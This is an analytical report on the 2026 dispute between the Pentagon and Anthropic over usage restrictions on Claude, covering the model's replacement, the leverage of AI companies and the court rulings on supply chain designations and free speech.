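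By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements covering networks for secret and top secret work with eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon's announcement gave the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentioned no other limits, although OpenAI had negotiated some. Signing an agreement did not put a company's model on a network, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish how many of the eight already had full authorisation.

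The Pentagon missed its own 180-day deadline of 1 September. If the last classified work moved by the end of that month, as Michael expected, the removal finished about four weeks late. That was slower than the most optimistic forecast in February but much faster than Saunders expected.

Unclassified work also took longer than officials had hoped. In February a defence official expected more leading models on GenAI.mil before summer. ChatGPT and Grok did not join Gemini there until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

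Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed GenAI.mil's missing features, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better. Staff could not connect GenAI.mil to their inboxes, for example, or link other software to it. Both accounts could be accurate if good replacement models are running on a poor platform.

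### What the seven months delayed

Removing Claude took seven months, but an official who wanted to use AI for mass surveillance, which Claude's terms forbade, did not need to wait for the removal to finish. The official needed only one other model that was good enough, on the right network and under looser terms.

Anthropic's refusal may have delayed the Pentagon by days or not at all on any task that Grok could do well. Grok had approval for classified use before the ban, under terms that allowed all lawful purposes, and it ran inside Maven during the war with Iran. If a task needed Claude's abilities, the delay would have lasted until a competitor caught up. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in late March that this could take months.

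The bulk commercial data at the centre of the talks was unclassified, so Claude's position on classified networks mattered even less for it. Gemini had been available on GenAI.mil since December 2025. A chat service that other programs cannot connect to is poorly suited to reading millions of records, but a government that wanted to do this could have bought a more suitable version.

The refusal was more successful at imposing costs. The Pentagon had to pay for new integrations and tests, retrain staff and rebuild software during a war, though it has not published a total. Most of the burden fell on officials who wanted Claude for work that Anthropic had no objection to, such as searching datasets and writing code. The disagreement was about two other uses, which the Pentagon said it did not want.

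The Pentagon also learned from the dispute to avoid depending on one company. Michael told CNBC in May that relying on one company was "irresponsible", and that the department now had several suppliers of both proprietary and open models. In its announcement, the War Department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". If OpenAI refuses something in 2027, the Pentagon should be able to replace its models faster than it replaced Claude. Anthropic's refusal may have been so disruptive partly because it was the first.

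The military can also ask for fewer limits when it orders a model. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The military could have innocent reasons for this, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. But a buyer with several competing suppliers is in a good position to get such a model, whatever its reasons.

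### Mythos and the value of a better model

Anthropic kept some bargaining power after the ban because it soon had a new model, Mythos, that the government wanted. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after the president's order, it announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Amodei held talks at the White House on 17 April, which were "productive and constructive" according to the court record.

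According to news reports from around that time, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, was preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos. NASA and the Pentagon's own NSA were reportedly starting to deploy it, though NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services after the ban. The government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic when the district court ruled in late August.

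A government will evidently deal with a supplier it has publicly denounced if the supplier's model is good enough. This is the best evidence in the five cases that a technical lead gives a company leverage. In 2018, by contrast, the Pentagon could find other companies to do Google's work on Maven, which was labeling drone footage, and had no comparable reason to win Google back.

Anthropic's gains from this leverage are less impressive. The talks did not end the Pentagon's ban, which a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed on 3 September after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. There is also no public sign that the government accepted the two restrictions in exchange for Mythos.

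Cooperation over Mythos was also easy because both sides wanted to find and fix weaknesses in important software, and Anthropic committed substantial resources at no cost to national security customers. It would be harder if an agency wanted Mythos for a purpose Anthropic forbade and had to either accept the restriction or use a weaker model. The Pentagon faced that choice over Claude in February and gave up the better model.

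A company also has to stay ahead with each new model to keep its leverage. If competitors are six months behind, a government that refuses the company's terms has to use a weaker model for six months, and can then get an equivalent one from someone else. Officials may accept the weaker model anyway if they think giving in would encourage other suppliers to make demands.

### How many companies would have to refuse?

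Suppose several companies can do the work and the government needs only one. It fails to find a supplier only if all of them refuse. If each company decides independently and has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all *n* companies refuse is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 33% for five companies and 17% for eight. So the government will probably find a supplier even when each company is very likely to refuse.

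Eight companies signed the May agreements, but Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide infrastructure, so the number of separate model suppliers is closer to five. For there to be even a 50% chance that all eight companies would refuse, each would need to refuse about 92% of the time.

An 80% chance of refusal looks far too high for the real companies. Four American developers had large Pentagon contracts in early 2026, and three of them agreed to lawful use. If each had independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance of three or more agreeing would have been only about 3%. OpenAI did negotiate limits, so the result is less surprising if its agreement is counted as a partial refusal.

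Companies also don't decide independently whether to refuse, because each watches what happens to the others. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described the Pentagon in February as demanding unrestricted access and showing that it would use aggressive tactics to get it. A competitor could see that refusing might cost it much more than one contract. Insiders later told Axios that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect business.

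When one company refuses, agreeing also becomes more profitable for the others. They can compete for its share of the work, and the last company willing to supply a model could charge almost any price. OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, which suggests how quickly a competitor can respond.

But a refusal can also encourage others. Employees at other companies may press their employers to do the same, and executives may find it easier to refuse once another company has. The table shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. In its second and third rows, one company has an 80% chance of refusing, and the others then react.

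| Assumption | All 5 refuse | All 8 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides independently, with an 80% chance of refusing | 33% | 17% |
| The first refusal frightens the others, whose chance falls to 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| The first refusal encourages the others, whose chance rises to 95% | 65% | 56% |

The 2026 dispute looks more like the second row than the third. The numbers are invented, but they help explain why a government might punish one company so severely. Replacing Anthropic solved the Pentagon's immediate problem, and punishing the company also discouraged other companies from refusing.

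The calculation also treats every supplier as ready to start at once. In February 2026 only two companies had models on the Pentagon's classified networks, so a second refusal, by xAI, would have left those networks without a model until the department approved another. A refusal has the most force before the government has lined up alternatives. A cloud host may have more power than the maker of any single model, because several models can depend on the same host. Microsoft's experience in Israel suggests that this power is also limited, at least when a customer can move its data to another cloud.

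### Refusing together

Companies could remove the fear of losing business to each other by agreeing that none of them will supply AI for mass domestic surveillance. That agreement might be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. These can include joint refusals to deal with a customer.

The closest precedent is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants had jointly refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers argued that better pay would give defendants better representation. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected an association's argument that its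 ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

AI companies would have a better argument than the Washington lawyers did, because they would not be asking for more money. A court might weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits instead of condemning it outright. Even so, few company lawyers would advise taking the legal risk. The companies would still be agreeing not to compete over terms that a very large customer wanted, and that customer is part of the same government as the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act.

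Companies have safer ways to reach a similar result. One company can publicly announce its own restriction, and competitors can independently adopt the same one, as long as they do not agree to do so together. Companies can also jointly lobby Congress for a law that binds all of them. OpenAI said it hoped its terms would help other labs work with the Pentagon, and wrote that the department planned a working group of AI labs, cloud providers and department officials. That group could spread common safeguards, but companies would be unlikely to organise a refusal there because Pentagon officials would be present.

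### Open models as a substitute

The government could still use open models if every leading lab lawfully refused to supply it. An agency that has downloaded an open model can run it without the developer's help, and the developer cannot take the copy back, even if the licence forbids the agency's use. Adding one adequate open model to the calculation above therefore reduces the chance of a complete refusal to zero.

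The Pentagon has already prepared for this. Michael described open models as a new effort at the department, and two of the eight companies in the May agreements, Nvidia and Reflection, are known for them. Nvidia makes the Nemotron models, which Palantir's Sankar listed among Claude's replacements. According to the German broadcaster DW, the startup Reflection makes powerful open-source AI.

A refusal can still matter when open models are available, because they may be worse than the best closed ones. If the best open model the Pentagon is willing to use matches what the leading labs had nine months ago, a refusal by all of those labs would set the government back by about nine months. Officials would also need computers and engineers to run the open model, although Palantir and the cloud companies sell that kind of help.

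That setback would matter more for weapons than for surveillance. A system that directs hundreds of drones in a battle needs to be fast and reliable, so commanders might well wait for a better model. Matching purchased location records to names and summarising the results is much less demanding. An older open model could do much of that work, and an agency could run it again on the doubtful cases.

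## How a government can punish or compel a company, and what courts allow

The US government can stop buying from a company whose usage restrictions it dislikes. Since a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026, the Pentagon can also exclude the company from its supply chain without showing that the company meant harm. A district court has blocked two broader punishments: a government-wide ban and an order that defence contractors stop doing any business with the company.

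The table lists the government's tools, roughly from mildest to most forceful. The administration used or threatened to use all of them against Anthropic between 9 January and 3 March 2026.

| Tool | Effect on the company | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Loses the contract | Lawful, unless the purpose is to punish speech |
| "Any lawful use" as a standard term | Must drop its restrictions or lose the sale | Probably lawful |
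| Government-wide ban | Loses every federal customer | District court blocked it as retaliation |
| Bar on contractors | Loses private customers that also sell to the military | District court struck it down |
| Section 3252 designation | Cannot supply the Pentagon's national security systems | District court struck it down |
| FASCSA designation | Cannot work for the Pentagon, even as a subcontractor | Appeals court upheld it 2–1 |
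| Defense Production Act | Must supply what the government orders | Untested against a usage restriction |

### Choosing another supplier and setting the terms

The government is nearly as free as a private buyer to choose its suppliers. The Supreme Court established this in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), and Anthropic has not disputed it. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had broken the law in several ways but was still "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her preliminary injunction of 26 March let the Pentagon switch from Claude to other suppliers.

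The First Amendment, which protects free speech, creates one important exception. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the amendment protects government contractors from losing their work because of what they say. Courts balance that protection against the government's interests as a customer.

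The exception protects a company's criticism better than its refusal to supply what the government wants, because such a refusal gives any customer an ordinary business reason to leave.

The government can go further by making "any lawful use" a standard contract term. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January required this in the Pentagon's AI contracts and gave officials 180 days to comply. In March the General Services Administration drafted a similar clause for civilian contracts, under which suppliers would give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for any lawful purpose.

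A standard contract term puts more pressure on a company than a demand in one negotiation. The negotiating official cannot trade it away, and a company that rejects it gives up every contract the department offers.

Companies would have difficulty challenging such a clause in court, because it concerns how the government uses something it has paid for. But the government can't attach any condition it likes to its money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may set conditions for the programme it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. By that reasoning, the Pentagon can insist on unrestricted use when it buys Claude, but it probably could not make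 Anthropic drop its restrictions for private customers or stop campaigning for AI regulation.

### The government-wide ban and the contractor boycott

President Trump's order of 27 February covered agencies that have nothing to do with war, so it went much further than ending a contract. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude at once. The head of the federal housing finance regulator announced on X that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

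Hegseth's order that afternoon also covered military contractors' private business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to military work. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had followed the order literally, Anthropic might have been unable to run Claude for anyone.

Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this boycott, and they asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. But Hegseth never withdrew the order, and the government's lawyer refused to agree to an injunction against it when Lin asked. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

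The Justice Department gave a much narrower account of the section 3252 designation. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, the department's lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work. They said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. Contractors could not have learned this from Hegseth's post alone.

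Lin's March injunction blocked both orders 27 days after the two men posted them, and her August judgment made the block permanent. She found that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, had unlawfully ended their use of Anthropic's products. She did not make that finding about five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

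Lin ruled that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked the power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. The ban failed because it was retaliation and came without notice, so the same order would be harder to challenge if a president gave it in neutral language after a proper review. Lin distinguished the case from one earlier in 2026, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted an executive order that had a real basis in national security and contained no retaliatory language.

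### Two laws on supply chain risk

The designation laws let the government exclude a supplier that might compromise its computer systems. Congress passed the first, section 3252, in 2010, when it worried that foreign components had left the Pentagon open to attack. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Congress passed FASCSA in 2018, after concern about suppliers such as the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

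| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any agency |
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | The agency's information technology |
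| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no "less intrusive" measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered. It does not provide the hearing that a contractor normally gets before the government bars it, presumably because Congress had foreign enemies in mind.

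Neither law obviously applied to an American company in a contract dispute. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called the section 3252 designation unprecedented. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment described FASCSA as rarely used and noted that the Pentagon had chosen it over winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

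The Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to keep selling, the opposite of a ban. Hegseth raised using the Act at the meeting on 24 February, but the Pentagon chose designation.

Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its most forceful part lets the president make a company accept an order and fill it before other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary for national defence. A person who wilfully disobeys faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

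Most uses of the Defense Production Act are routine. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of orders a year, largely so that suppliers fill military orders before civilian ones. Presidents occasionally go further, as when Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators in 2020. In 2023 Biden used a separate part of the act, on gathering information about industry, to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests.

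How far the act could reach into an AI company depends on what the government orders:

1. Keep supplying the existing model. This is close to the act's ordinary use, and the government would probably win.
2. Supply the existing model without the two restrictions. This would need no engineering, because the restrictions on Claude Gov were contract terms. The legal question is harder.
3. Train a new model that does what the old one refuses to do. This is the most doubtful use of the act.

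Anthropic could challenge the second kind of order under the act's regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Every Claude customer accepts some usage policy, so the company could call the restrictions part of its regular terms. The government could reply that Anthropic had already loosened those terms for the military, which suggests they are negotiable. It could also rely on its power to allocate services under conditions it sets. No court has decided which argument is better.

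Anthropic could also object to an order to retrain Claude for autonomous killing, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic does not sell such a model. But Anthropic does train special models for national security customers, so the government could describe the order as more of the same work.

The second objection is that an order to retrain a model would compel speech, because the training expresses the company's judgment about how the model should behave. Apple made a similar argument in its 2016 dispute with the FBI, which ended before an appeals court could consider it. Appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but they protect what code does less than what it expresses. Anthropic's written principles for Claude would probably get more protection than a change that only made the model better at recognising tanks.

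In practice, forcing the company's engineers to build a model they object to would also increase the risk of hidden changes, which the Pentagon says it fears. Threatening to use the act may therefore be more useful to the government than ordering the company to retrain the model.

The threat also weakened the government's position in court. Lin pointed out that using the act would mean treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and that days after the threat, the Pentagon declared the company a danger to national security.

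### Whether a refusal makes a supplier a security risk

The two courts disagreed most visibly about what a supply chain risk is, and much of that disagreement comes from the wording of the laws.

Section 3252 applies only if an "adversary" is involved. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic met the definition because its restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin rejected this argument because she read the law as covering hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in contract talks. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary just by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

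The government also argued that a company unable to get its way might turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing to connect the two. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models, so only its distrust of Anthropic set the company apart from other developers.

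Even if the definition had applied, the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees but did not discuss milder measures in them. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

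FASCSA is easier for the government to satisfy. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in that case for a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The test is whether "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks changes the product's design and denies the user a function. On that reading, a developer that acts from conscience can be as much of a risk as a spy, because the company's motive does not matter.

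The majority said the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, citing the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, the government tasks those restrictions had blocked, and the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation.

The first reason is the strongest. A commander cannot know in advance everything a model will refuse, and finding out during an operation could be dangerous. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president,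 and filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

The other two reasons are weaker, because the best-documented refusals involved the commercial version of Claude, and before the designation Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the overseas use.

The first reason would also apply to every leading AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and no one can fully predict what any of those models will do. If that is enough, the Pentagon could designate any of its current AI suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. A designation must still be necessary, and there must be no milder alternative,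 but these requirements restrain an agency only if judges are willing to examine its claims to have met them.

FASCSA can be read more narrowly. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Here "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress meant hostile interference. On that reading, the law would not cover an openly disclosed safety feature. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, disagreed with her colleagues about whether Anthropic met the definition. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

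### Whether the government punished speech

The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile, because both courts looked at largely the same events. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

Under the test Lin applied, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech.

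Lin relied mainly on the government's own words. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a security concern before the dispute. Michael also kept negotiating after the designation, which makes little sense if he thought the company might poison its software.

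The government answered that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the punishment came only after the refusal. The same lawyers later argued that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin thought this undermined their earlier answer, because it implied that signing the contract would not have removed the danger.

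The timing gives the majority in Washington some support. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to a deadline for accepting the term. The dispute was already in the news by then, so anger at the publicity may also have been a motive, but the threat shows that Hegseth was asking the company to accept the term.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The Pentagon would plausibly have excluded a company that refused its terms without saying anything publicly. It is much harder to believe that, if Anthropic had stayed quiet, the housing regulator would have stopped using Claude or Hegseth would have tried to cut the company off from its private customers. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strongest for the broadest measures, which were never before the D.C. Circuit.

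The courts still disagree about the narrower exclusion. Lin held that the section 3252 designation was also retaliation, while the appeals court accepted a similar designation signed by the same man on the same day. The disagreement matters for other companies because a company that refuses usually also explains its refusal publicly. If a court describes the punishment as a response to the refusal rather than the explanation, the First Amendment gives the company little help.

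### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair process before taking away certain rights. A company can sue if the government damages its reputation and also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts, but it can't sue over reputational damage alone. Lawyers call this "stigma-plus". The classic case is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker and forbidding sales to her.

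Lin found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Chinese firm Hesai was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the Pentagon labelled it a "Chinese military company".

A hearing would have been useful, since a short letter from Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken warning that the company might disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic learned the basis for the designation only during the lawsuit.

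The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a hearing held after the exclusion. FASCSA lets an agency delay notice when an urgent security interest requires it, and the majority found that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. The petition for rehearing disputes this, arguing that Hegseth skipped a step Congress required.

The government's claim of urgency fits poorly with its decision to give itself about six months to remove Claude and to keep using it in a war. It could answer that removing Claude overnight would have endangered the troops who relied on it. That would explain why the removal was slow, but not why the Pentagon couldn't have spent a week hearing from Anthropic first.

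### Why both rulings stand, and what could change them

The two judgments can both stand because each court ruled on a different law. Only the D.C. Circuit can review actions taken under FASCSA, so Lin could not review that designation. The D.C. Circuit did not review section 3252 or the two social media orders. A judge in California also does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, because California falls under the Ninth Circuit.

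Anthropic won the broader case but is still excluded from the Pentagon. The designation that remains in force blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again but are not required to.

This division was already visible in the spring. On 8 April, less than two weeks after Lin's injunction, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judges acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" on which they had almost no precedent. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They left out the effect on other companies, which may be the larger harm.

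Unlike an ordinary appeals ruling, the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA applies nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it, because no other court can hear these challenges. The head of any agency can also use the law. The Treasury, for example, could exclude Anthropic by making its own written finding, and several agencies doing the same could rebuild much of the ban that Lin blocked. Each would have to explain why Claude endangered the agency's systems, which would be harder for a department that uses Claude to summarise documents.

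Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Such rehearings are uncommon, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. A rehearing would not by itself restore access to Claude, because the court has refused to suspend the designation while the case continues.

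The California judgment may not be final either. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight it, though it is unclear whether the government has appealed. The government had already appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Lin on free speech, the two appeals courts will disagree, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

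### What a refusal costs, and whom it deters

The documented losses are much smaller than those Anthropic feared. In the clearest example in the district court's record, a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers, many of them alarmed, asked Anthropic about the government's actions, and investors raised similar concerns. Some defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude.

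Anthropic forecast far worse losses if all the measures took full effect. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue and valuation had grown during the spring. Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

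That answer is only partly convincing. The injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, which remained in force all spring while Anthropic grew. A company with large commercial sales therefore seems able to survive the part of the punishment that courts have so far allowed, but the same punishment could ruin a start-up that sells mainly to the military.

A company deciding whether to refuse has to consider the worst outcome as well as the likely one. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. If the full set of punishments would cost $2 billion, the low end of "multiple billions", then even a 5% chance of suffering them adds an expected cost of $100 million, the same as losing a year of the contract at its maximum value.

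| Chance of the full punishment | Expected cost of retaliation | Compared with a year of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | One-fifth |
| 5% | $100 million | The same |
| 25% | $500 million | Five times |

Lin's judgment makes such a punishment less likely to last, but a court cannot prevent the first few weeks of damage. Anthropic sued quickly and could afford to fight in two courts at once, and it still had to wait 27 days for its injunction. A smaller company might go out of business before it won its case.

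Customers of a company that refuses the government's demands also have reason to leave it, even when the law does not require them to. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" because software they sold to the government already contained work that Claude had helped produce. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. That may be simpler than keeping Claude for private clients and proving that none of its output reaches a Pentagon project.

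Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the decision could make other contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Trade associations want more protection for their members, but those members are also the companies that would have to decide whether to refuse the government.

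So far, the evidence that punishing Anthropic deters other companies consists mostly of predictions. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lawful use before the government punished Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain why they first agreed. In the Washington case, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, but neither company filed one. The companies may have held back out of caution, commercial rivalry or agreement with the Pentagon.

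Informing the public about what a government wants is the one thing that refusals have done fairly well, and it will suffer most if companies do become more cautious. A company can turn down a contract quietly with little risk, since the government may never have a reason to punish it. If it explains its refusal in public and is punished, it now has to hope that a court will see the punishment as a response to the explanation and not to the refusal.

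## Whether companies keep their own restrictions

A company can drop a usage restriction without any government forcing it to, and most large AI companies have dropped or loosened at least one this way. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each removed or narrowed a broad limit on military work, though no official is known to have threatened them. Anthropic also loosened its terms, but it kept two limits when the Pentagon threatened to punish it for them.

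### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

After the staff protests over Project Maven, Google published AI principles in June 2018 that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles did not ban military work in general. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would still help the armed forces in areas such as veterans' health care and search and rescue, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. He did not specify how anyone could hold Google to the principles.

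In October 2018, Google cited its AI principles as one reason for not bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It also lacked some government certifications the contract required, so it may have been unlikely to win anyway.

Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. The new principles set three broad aims (innovation, responsible development and collaboration), and the company now asks whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh" its risks. It also promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, and that companies sharing their values should help support national security.

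The first explanation is weak because the old list did not rule out general-purpose tools. Its weapons pledge covered only technologies made mainly to hurt people. The second explains more, since a company that wants to help defend democracies could reasonably decide to build weapons for them. But that would mean Google had changed its mind about weapons, which it did not openly announce.

Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who criticised the Pentagon agreement in April 2026, later resigned over it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalls that the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". Turner objects that judging each case on its merits is not a principle, because a principle is meant to settle the answer before anyone is tempted.

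Google can still turn down work under the new approach. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Two months later it agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified work and "any lawful government purpose". Google seems to distinguish building a particular weapon from selling a general tool, much as it did in 2018. The old weapons pledge might therefore have allowed the Gemini agreement.

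In 2026, Google publicly opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A spokesperson repeated this position in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google's agreement with the Pentagon contains similar wording, but experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that it puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor who studies AI governance, considered the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

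### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had removed the military ban. The new policy still barred users from harming themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply", but would not say whether the ban on harm generally ruled out military use.

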